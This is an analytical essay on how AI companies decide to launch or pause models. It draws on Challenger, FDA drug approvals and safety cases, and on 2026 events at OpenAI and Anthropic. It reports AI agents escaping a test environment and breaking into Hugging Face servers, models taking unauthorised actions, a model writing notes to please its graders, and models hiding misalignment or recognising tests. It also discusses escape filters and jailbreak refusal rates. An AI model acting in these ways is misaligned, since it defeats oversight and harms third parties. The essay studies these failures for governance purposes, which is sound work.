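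The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of the decision to launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. On her account, people at NASA and Thiokol mostly followed the rules. Each shuttle that came home with slightly damaged seals made the damage seem more normal, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it. Her account is more worrying than one that blames reckless managers, because punishing rule-breakers would not have kept the standard from slipping.

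AI models could get worse in the same gradual way if a company compared each version only with the one before. A safer process would also compare every candidate with a fixed older version and with the example conversations on file. The company could also require that its board be told of any concern that managers have overridden twice in a row, and could attach the original objection to the record. NASA's top officials never learned that Thiokol had first recommended in writing against launching.

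After losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, NASA gave senior engineers and safety officials authority independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Reporting lines are also at issue at OpenAI. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said that the research leaders for all three tracked capabilities reported to its head of safety. However, the chief executive still has the final say on launches.

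The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposes that four groups should all have to approve a risky deployment, and that each should have a "big red button" for emergencies. It argues that this would have prevented the Challenger launch, because the engineers could advise but had no veto. That is only half right, because Thiokol as a company did have something close to a veto. Hardy would not launch against its advice, but its managers gave up that veto within half an hour. A veto would have made a difference only if Boisjoly or Thompson had held it personally. Boisjoly did not ask for one, and told the commission that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide.

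### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that would give some individuals a veto. They cover reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models. Before starting or continuing such a run, the training team would have to write a structured argument that the run is safe. As 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, several checks would then follow:

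- Someone outside the team that wrote the argument writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in it and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the argument. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety argument and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
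- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety argument, a plan for pausing all the related runs takes effect at once.

These rules would have helped a good deal before the Challenger launch in January 1986. They rightly require the team to show that its run is safe. The dissent report makes objecting somebody's job, so a warning depends less on one person's courage. The author might still write something dutiful and mild, so OpenAI would do well to let anyone who disagrees add to the report.

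The three vetoes are less independent than they look, because the head of research and the chief scientist presumably want the run to succeed. Much therefore depends on the head of safety, whom the chief executive could presumably replace. Performance reviews that cut a leader's bonus over an incident encourage the leader to prevent incidents, but could also encourage them to call one minor. The automatic pause only partly avoids this problem, since an employee can acknowledge an alert without acting on it.

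OpenAI presents the guidelines as initial and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), each reviewer "should" have a veto, and OpenAI has begun to put the recommendations into practice. It does not appear to have announced which of them are fully in force, so the dissent report, the vetoes and the link to performance reviews are best regarded as goals it is still working towards. Some automatic stops seem to exist, but the trigger described in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) is a model reaching the internet during training, not an unanswered alert.

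But the guidelines apply to training, and the April 2025 framework still governs launches. The head of safety might therefore be able to veto training a model but only advise on whether to release it. OpenAI could fix this quite easily by extending the dissent report and the vetoes to launches.

### Decisions and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 left the launch decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Employees could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to that officer, or to the board if the report concerned the officer.

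This kind of channel works well for reporting a broken rule, but not for an employee who thinks the model is dangerous even though everyone followed the rules, because that disagreement is not a breach. Qualitative criteria will produce many such disagreements. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite probably left more of them outside the channel, since it kept fewer binding rules about withholding a model.

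The Trust's newer right to request an outside review of a risk report is closer to an appeal, since the reviewers can disagree with the company's judgment, but they cannot stop a release. OpenAI's board can reverse a launch decision. This is a stronger formal power, but a board that meets occasionally will rarely know about an objection unless someone is required to report it.

### Whether it is safe to object

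Rules about vetoes and appeals achieve little if people are afraid to use them or if nobody has to respond. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI had no rule that made their warning stop anything. A dissent report that the training team had to answer might have forced a proper discussion.

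Within days of publishing its guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK covered the dismissals on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later, OpenAI gave the public explanation that Chan (2026) describes in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

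The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and warn that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

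The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that works with dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and people who care about safety can break them. OpenAI may have good reasons for not discussing its former employees in detail. But the effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened, and a vague explanation lets them assume the worst. If the rule was clear, OpenAI could restate it without discussing the three. Wang had also co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, so the company lost one of the people who knew most about the kind of argument its reviewers were supposed to judge.

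*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is hardly neutral, but part of the argument holds whichever account of the dismissals is correct. OpenAI investigated and judged the matter itself, and published only its conclusion. Whistleblower laws may help some employees afterwards, but the model may already be public by then.

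In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November article for Axios, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

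Two dozen sources are few compared with the number of people who work at the two companies, and those who talk to reporters may be unusually worried. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Either company could find out with an anonymous poll before each major release, and could publish the result. People seem more willing to object in large groups, but a reviewer with a veto usually has to object alone. Korbak and his colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and a company would find it much harder to dismiss 394 people than three.

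OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work. The employees were also debating whether the companies should keep future models for internal use only. A veto over public launches would not cover a model that thousands of employees were already using. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A launch criterion should therefore also cover wide internal use.

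### What a veto costs

Managers have reasonable grounds for disliking vetoes. Suppose that three reviewers judge each model independently, and that each of them objects to 60% of bad models and 10% of good ones. The choice of voting rule then makes a large difference:

| What it takes to stop a release | Bad models stopped | Good models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One objection | 94% | 27% |
| Two objections | 65% | 3% |
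| Three objections | 22% | 0.1% |

If one candidate in ten is bad, the single veto stops about 29 more bad models per 1,000 candidates than the majority rule, but also about 219 more good ones. The single veto is the better rule if releasing a bad model does more than about eight times as much damage as needlessly holding up a good one. That seems likely for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. It is less clear for a model whose tone has become slightly irritating, and a majority vote may be good enough there.

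The damage from a false alarm depends mostly on how long the veto lasts. If each veto held a release for two weeks, the single-veto rule would delay good models by about four days on average. If vetoes were permanent, the company would lose more than a quarter of its good models, and its managers would soon find a way around the rule. So a veto should probably expire after a fixed time unless a second reviewer renews it or the team has failed to answer the objection. The company could let one named executive override it sooner if the board received the objection, in the reviewer's own words, the same day.

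A veto that reviewers are afraid to use is harder to detect. Suppose that worry about their careers makes the three reviewers half as likely to object to any model, good or bad. One objection still stops a release, but the rule now catches only 66% of bad models, about as many as a majority vote would catch if the reviewers were not afraid. It still stops 14% of good models, about five times as many as that majority vote would.

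Reviewers can also stop objecting without anyone threatening them. If every veto leads to a week of arguments and most turn out to be false alarms, a tired reviewer will start saving objections for the worst cases. Reviewers may also assume that someone else will object. It would help to require each reviewer to write "go" or "no go" before hearing the others, and to count a missing answer as "no go". NASA instead asked everyone on a conference call whether they disagreed, after Thiokol's managers had announced their decision.

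If nobody has used a veto for two years, the models may all have been safe, or the reviewers may have given up. The company could find out by occasionally sending the reviewers a safety argument with a serious flaw planted in it, without telling them which one. If all three reviewers approved it, the company would have good reason to doubt their earlier approvals.

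## Putting the reasons for a judgment in writing

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the public learned why mainly from an executive's comments to a reporter. The company explained its decision to launch an update in April 2025 only after the update had failed. A veto works better if anyone who stops a launch, or overrides an objection, has to write down the reasons at the time, because other people can then check the reasoning for weaknesses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long written such explanations, and its central test is as qualitative as any criterion in the AI companies' frameworks.

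### The FDA's five rows

The FDA may approve a drug only if it is safe and effective. Every drug can harm somebody, so the agency counts a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks, which it has to judge without a formula. In 2012 Congress required the agency to adopt a structured framework for this judgment but did not change the criteria for approval. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), non-binding guidance for drug companies, describes the framework.

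Reviewers fill in a table with four rows, for the condition, the current treatments, the drug's benefit, and its risk and how doctors could manage it. One column holds the evidence and its uncertainties. The other holds the reviewers' conclusions and their reasons. A fifth row then weighs everything together. For aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, the first four rows might have looked roughly like this:

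| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Alzheimer's gradually destroys memory and independence, and is fatal | Patients may reasonably accept considerable risk |
| Current treatments | Existing drugs ease symptoms for a while, and none slows the disease | The need for a better drug is great |
| Benefit | One of two matching trials found slower decline at the high dose, and the other did not | Disputed |
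| Risk and its management | Scans showed brain swelling in about 35% of high-dose patients, mostly without symptoms | Doctors can manage the risk with regular scans |

Two reviewers could agree on everything in the middle column and still disagree about the right-hand one. A reader would then know that they agreed on the facts and differed only in their judgment.

The first two rows determine how much uncertainty the agency will tolerate. The FDA may accept more uncertainty about a drug for a serious disease that has no good treatment, and accepts less risk in a preventive medicine for healthy people. Most updates to a popular chatbot resemble the preventive medicine, because users already have a model that works.

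### Aducanumab

Biogen stopped both of its large trials of aducanumab in March 2019 after an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. Once more data came in, one trial seemed to show a benefit. Patients on the high dose declined 22% less than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The high dose had no measurable benefit in the other trial, but Biogen still applied for approval.

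In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether the favourable trial, viewed without regard to the unfavourable one, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. The FDA then asked whether that trial could serve as the primary evidence of effectiveness in light of all the other evidence. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA's clinical reviewers found the favourable trial persuasive, but its statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, argued that Biogen had not established a benefit and needed to run another trial.

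On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab on a different ground. Under its accelerated approval procedure, it can approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA decided this was enough, provided Biogen ran a further trial. The committee had never voted on whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients.

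Later that month the agency published its internal reviews, which showed why its statisticians had opposed the approval and why their superiors had overruled them. Publication did not prevent the override, but it helped others respond. Three members of the committee resigned. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited its coverage to patients in clinical trials. Few people ever took the drug, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling it and end the further trial, which therefore never settled whether aducanumab works. The FDA's reasoning was not absurd, since a later amyloid-removing drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial, but the agency turned to that reasoning after its first argument had failed.

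An AI company's written reasons would have less effect after a launch. Medicare could refuse to pay for aducanumab, but no comparable institution decides whether people may use a new chatbot. The record therefore has to have most of its effect before release. One way to achieve this is to require managers who change the grounds for a launch to let the people who objected answer the new argument before the decision.

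The FDA published its reasons for approving drugs long before it routinely published its reasons for rejecting them. Companies could describe their rejections as they liked, and a 2015 analysis by FDA staff found that their announcements left out about 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 rejection letters for products it later approved. In September it added 89 letters for pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly.

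AI companies could usefully also publish their reasons for holding a model back. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and said it had no plans to release the model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), could only guess that it might be too specialised or too dangerous. If it was too dangerous, a published explanation would have shown how Anthropic decides against a release.

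### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case is more demanding than the FDA's table because its author has to connect the evidence to the conclusion. It starts with a claim, such as that a model will not help a novice make a nerve agent. The evidence might be that the model refused all 500 test requests. The author then has to give an argument for why a model that refused those requests would also refuse a determined novice. Finally, the author lists the possible reasons the claim could be wrong, which engineers call defeaters. For example, the novice might rephrase the request in a way that nobody tested, or the test requests might have leaked into the model's training data.

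People leave out the argument more often than any other part. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published template for AI developers that supports the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone. Without an argument, a reader can check that the tests took place but not whether they were the right tests.

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. AI researchers began to take a serious interest in them in 2024. Among the leading developers, Anthropic has published the most detailed attempts at this kind of argument. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The company published its first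 full *Risk Report* in February 2026 and a second, 186 pages long, in August.

### One claim from the August 2026 report

The August report treats a model's internal reasoning as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, and if it could influence what the model does. Anthropic separates misalignment it already knows about from two unknown kinds. One is pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a wide range of situations. The other appears only in particular contexts. For each of the three kinds,

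risk = chance that it occurs × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents,

and the total for naturally arising misalignment is the sum of the three. Mowshowitz points out that this is only an accounting identity, and that nobody knows how to measure the terms. It does at least tell a critic which term to dispute.

The third of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 concerns the first term for the pervasive kind: "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely." Anthropic offers four arguments for it:

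1. Experience with its earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
2. Experiments in which Anthropic deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". The bad behaviour in those models was not subtle, so people would probably have noticed it elsewhere.
3. It is "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training given to these models produced it.
4. It is unlikely given the results of the company's alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad behaviour and hidden goals.

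None of the four arguments is enough by itself to support "very unlikely". Anthropic can combine them to reach that conclusion only if they are reasonably independent of each other. But they all depend to some extent on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to misbehave while hiding it from the people and systems that check them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without this one.

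Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a reader begins with a 20% suspicion that a model is pervasively misaligned, and each of four independent arguments is five times as likely to look reassuring if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. Four reassuring arguments would then cut the suspicion to 0.04%. But if there is also a 10% chance that the model could hide well enough to make all four look reassuring whatever the truth, the suspicion falls only to about 2.5%, roughly 60 times as high as in the first case. Further arguments with the same weakness would barely reduce it, so Anthropic would do better to test the first claim harder than to add a fifth argument for the third.

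The report lists some reasons its claims could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Anthropic argues that test recognition only partly undermines its assessment. Mowshowitz objects that it would undermine the assessment most in the case that matters, because a dangerously misaligned model has the most reason to behave well in a test. He also notes that Anthropic had overlooked an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. That weakens any argument that Anthropic would have noticed if something were badly wrong. Even so, he agrees with the third claim, because he thinks somebody would probably have spotted misalignment that widespread.

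Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft with the company's internal records, which took 24 minutes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the results. The model found the section candid and mostly faithful to the records, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that some evaluations had leaked into training data, which bears directly on the fourth argument. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it had lacked the time to address the first two in more detail. Mythos 5 had a conflict of interest, which it acknowledged, because it was reviewing an argument about its own safety. The faults it identified are therefore more useful than its overall approval. Outside reviewers have also examined the section, although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review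 of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from.

### From "very low" to "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low in February to low in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic said that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating and that the change reflected greater uncertainty. The model's review showed that senior people at the company had argued on both sides.

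Raising the rating was sensible. If surprising incidents keep happening, a company should become less sure of its reasoning, even when it cannot yet identify the faulty step. But it is hard to see how the arguments could still have supported "very low". As Mowshowitz observes, the report's eighth claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. Perhaps "low" has a looser meaning there, but readers cannot tell, because the report does not strictly define "low" and "very low". Mowshowitz would have chosen "medium", and nothing in the report shows that he is wrong.

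A company could make such ratings more informative by giving a range, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year, and saying what it would do differently if the rating rose one level. Anthropic's policy no longer contains a general bar on release, so the move from "very low" to "low" did not by itself require the company to withhold any model.

The report also changes the basis for a judgment, a little like the FDA did. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop novel weapons. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic writes that its models may give relevant people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The narrower wording may well describe the real danger better, but a reader told only that no model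 has crossed the threshold would not know that one might have crossed the old one.

### What AI companies left out when they borrowed the idea

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but much less of the practice. Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late. They explain why a finished model is safe to release, usually because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Engineers traditionally begin a safety case with the first design decisions and maintain it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices made throughout its development, so test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument for its safety.

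In the older practice, engineers also begin by searching for hazards, or potential sources of harm, whereas AI safety cases tend to start from a short list of catastrophes. One influential proposal counts only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, so a safety case under it could leave out the psychological harms of flattery. In its report, Anthropic considers eight specific ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and claims this analysis is sufficient. But addressing the dangers people have identified gives little evidence about any they missed.

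A careful argument can fail because of something it leaves out. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where roughly 50,000 contractors chatted with its models to help train them. Its February report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. A later review of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating for chemical and biological risk from very low to low. It also concluded that similar problems it did not know about had become more likely.

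Two other parts of the older practice would be easy to adopt. A hazard log lists each known hazard, what the company has done about it and what it still has to do. For each remaining risk, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. British regulators expect risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly" meant three times, a company would have to spend $1 million to prevent $400,000 of expected harm, but not to prevent $300,000.

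Feakins and colleagues give an example in which a developer accepts some extra sycophancy in order to train a model on human feedback. After April 2025 that example is uncomfortable, because a company could follow the procedure and still accept the wrong risk. But someone would have had to sign the decision, and the next team would have found sycophancy listed in the log.

Safety cases have failed in the older industries as well. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what everyone wanted to believe. An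 AI company that has released 20 models without a catastrophe could easily make the same mistake and assume that the next one is safe.

Feakins and colleagues give a worked example that covers only two hazards in outline, which does not show that the fuller method works for AI. They also accept that many of the older quantitative methods may not work well for systems as uncertain as these. The AI field also lacks the detailed industry standards that engineers in other fields use to derive their requirements. A company could still start by keeping a hazard log and naming a risk owner, since neither requires such standards.

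### Would safety cases license dangerous releases?

Westover's more fundamental objection is that nobody yet knows how to argue soundly that a dangerously capable model is safe. The system he criticises would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe, and to halt development if they were not convinced. He adds that auditors without clear standards could favour some companies over others. He also argues that rules about release miss other dangers, such as a foreign government stealing the methods for building an unreleased model.

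The most direct reply is that if the company has to show that a model is safe and nobody knows how to show that, the model should stay unreleased. Westover would presumably answer that auditors will find it very difficult to keep saying no. The aducanumab case supports him, because the FDA approved the drug even though it had legal authority and expert staff, and a committee had voted against approval. But the FDA has also issued hundreds of rejection letters, which show that a powerful regulator can apply a qualitative standard and make companies do more work before selling their products. A lot therefore depends on who judges the safety case, and a committee appointed by the company's own chief executive would probably find it as hard to say no as Westover fears.

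A second reply is that a written argument can expose weakness as well as hide it. Mowshowitz became modestly less confident that the risk was low after reading Anthropic's report, because he had expected stronger arguments. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had made a similar complaint, arguing that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that his criticism applies mainly to the thinner version used in AI. Their reply also answers part of Westover's point about release, but not his worry about theft, since engineers have traditionally handled security separately from safety.

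Westover would rather begin with blunt limits, such as barring companies from using any model made in the last six months for AI research and capping the computing power they use for that research. Such limits are much easier to enforce than a judgment about safety, but they apply regardless of how risky a particular model is, so they would delay a harmless one and eventually allow a dangerous one. Westover also wants governments to keep assessing risk and to consider the results. The two approaches can therefore work together, with fixed limits controlling the overall pace and written judgments deciding individual launches. Because current safety arguments are so weak, a company should stop a launch if the safety case is bad, but should not approve one just because the case is plausible.

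### A launch judgment on one page

A 186-page report is too long to write for every update, and few people would read it. The form below fits on about one page and combines the FDA's two columns with the claim and doubts of a safety case. Heron 4.1 is an invented update to a public chatbot. Ten testers tried it separately under a rule that four flags automatically block a release.

The claim is that Heron 4.1 will not encourage false or dangerous beliefs more often than Heron 4.0, the current version.

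| Row | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Heron 4.0 works well, though users complain that it is slow | Nothing is urgent, so doubts about safety should count heavily |
| Alternatives | Engineers could add the faster software to Heron 4.0 in three weeks | Waiting would cost little |
| Benefit | Heron 4.1 answers 30% faster, and users preferred it in 56% of comparisons | The speed is a real gain. Flattery could explain the preference, so it counts for little |
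| Risk | Three of ten testers reported too much agreement. In 2,000 replayed conversations, Heron 4.1 endorsed a false belief 31 times and Heron 4.0 did so 18 times. Chance could explain the gap, and few of these users were distressed | Heron 4.1 is probably somewhat worse, and nobody knows how it treats the most vulnerable users |
| Risk management | The company could restore Heron 4.0 within a day | This would shorten any harm but could not undo it |

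| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the weakest step in the argument? | Assuming that the replayed conversations resemble those of users in distress |
| What would defeat the claim? | One confirmed case of Heron 4.1 encouraging someone to stop necessary medication, or a clear gap between the versions with distressed users |
| What is the main objection, in the objector's words? | "It agrees with me faster when I sound upset. I can't prove it yet." (R. Osei, tester) |
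| How did the team answer it? | It ran 60 new conversations with upset users. Heron 4.1 endorsed a false belief in 5 and Heron 4.0 in 2, which is too few to settle the matter. Osei still objects |
| Has the argument for release changed since testing began? | Yes. The team first cited user preference and now cites speed. Osei replied that Heron 4.0 could have the same speed in three weeks |
| What is the decision, and who made it? | No release. L. Marsh, head of product, decided and owns the remaining risk from Heron 4.0. The head of research disagreed because the measured gap was small |
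| What would change the decision? | No meaningful gap in 1,000 further conversations with upset users, and no new objection after Osei and two fresh testers have tried the model again |
| What does the decision-maker expect? | Marsh thinks there is a 70% chance that those conversations will confirm the fault |

The company can score the forecast in the last row. If Marsh gives a 70% chance on ten such occasions and the fault is real on only two, Marsh is too suspicious of new models, and the company can take that into account.

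## Stopping and restarting: the training pauses of 2026

The form for Heron 4.1 lists what would change the decision to hold it back. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their most advanced training in 2026, but neither appears to have told the public beforehand, in any detail, what would allow that training to resume. The pauses mostly concerned training rather than launches, but they are the best available evidence on whether AI companies will stop because of a judgment. They also show how much outsiders can learn about a decision to restart.

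### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI immediately stopped research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in.

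On 7 August, OpenAI found a second reason to slow down. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the Preparedness Framework required this slowdown and that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release.

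The two-week pause began in July, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra, so the framework can explain only the later restrictions.

OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run for longer. On 18 August the company was still using smaller runs to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", without specifying how much evidence it needed. Meanwhile it set new safety and security requirements for the large run's environment. It restarted the run on 28 August, once those requirements were in place, and announced the restart four days later.

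OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for writing the requirements so late, since nobody can list detailed repairs for a failure they don't yet understand. But the people who wrote them knew that the company's largest run was waiting, and outsiders cannot tell whether the requirements were based on what was needed for safety or on what engineers could finish by the end of August. It is also unclear whether the run had begun before the hold, because OpenAI called it "planned" on 18 August and later said it had "restarted" it.

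### Which words in "Critical" need judgment

A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI repeated on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The first is that, with no person helping, it can build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is that, told only what to achieve, the model can plan a cyberattack on "hardened targets" and carry it out from start to finish, using "novel strategies".

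Testers can settle parts of this definition by checking whether an exploit works and whether the logs show that a person helped. But somebody has to judge how many systems count as "many", which ones are "hardened" and "critical", and whether a strategy is "novel".

OpenAI's evidence shows how much these words leave to judgment. In expert-led tests, Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It also found two previously unknown flaws while working on a benchmark of 20 recently disclosed ones. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that this wasn't "many" systems. An older benchmark would not have settled the argument, because Astra scored 100% on it and OpenAI suspected that test material had leaked into the model's training data. OpenAI took the more cautious view and applied the label, even though it then needed stronger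 safeguards before release.

### From "cannot rule out" to "sufficient" in 25 days

OpenAI confirmed Astra as Critical and declared in the same post that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The public therefore had no chance to ask what the safeguards would have to achieve before OpenAI decided they were sufficient.

OpenAI did publish some useful evidence. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of

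1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

Other safeguards, such as automatic filters and tighter limits on suspicious accounts, would then have to stop the attack. OpenAI gave no figure for how well all the layers worked together, and it was still running a new round of adversarial testing when it announced its judgment. It planned to restrict the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.

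Another test gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of runs, because a model that cheats 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 runs without cheating. The test also used the version of Astra that OpenAI was about to release, so it is weaker evidence about the large training run, which was meant for future versions.

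### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After its models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during outside cybersecurity tests, the company paused those tests for unreleased models. It also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks) for several weeks. During the pause, it built an automatic filter to catch models that try to escape.

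By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of this training. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed an improved version of the filter. This description of the remaining work is more specific than OpenAI's phrase "certain frontier training". But Anthropic did not give the dates of the pause or say how reliable the filter had to be.

In February, Anthropic had dropped its general commitment to pause, so probably no published rule required it to stop. The pause had little visible effect on its products. On 1 September, a day after the announcement, the company released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the British government's AI Security Institute had not tested Mythos 5.1 before its release.

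Two earlier decisions at Anthropic are more relevant to qualitative criteria. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this and some other odd behaviour as signs that the model was learning to please its graders. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version. This is close to the kind of decision OpenAI failed to make in April 2025, although three days of training is a small loss compared with a cancelled launch.

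In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated each one only after fixing it. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and set "strict exit criteria" that teams had to meet before returning to their usual jobs. Most teams had met them by early summer. Anthropic has not published the criteria, so nobody outside the company can tell how strict they were. Human reviewers checking the environments sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left faulty environments in training.

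### OpenAI's second pause

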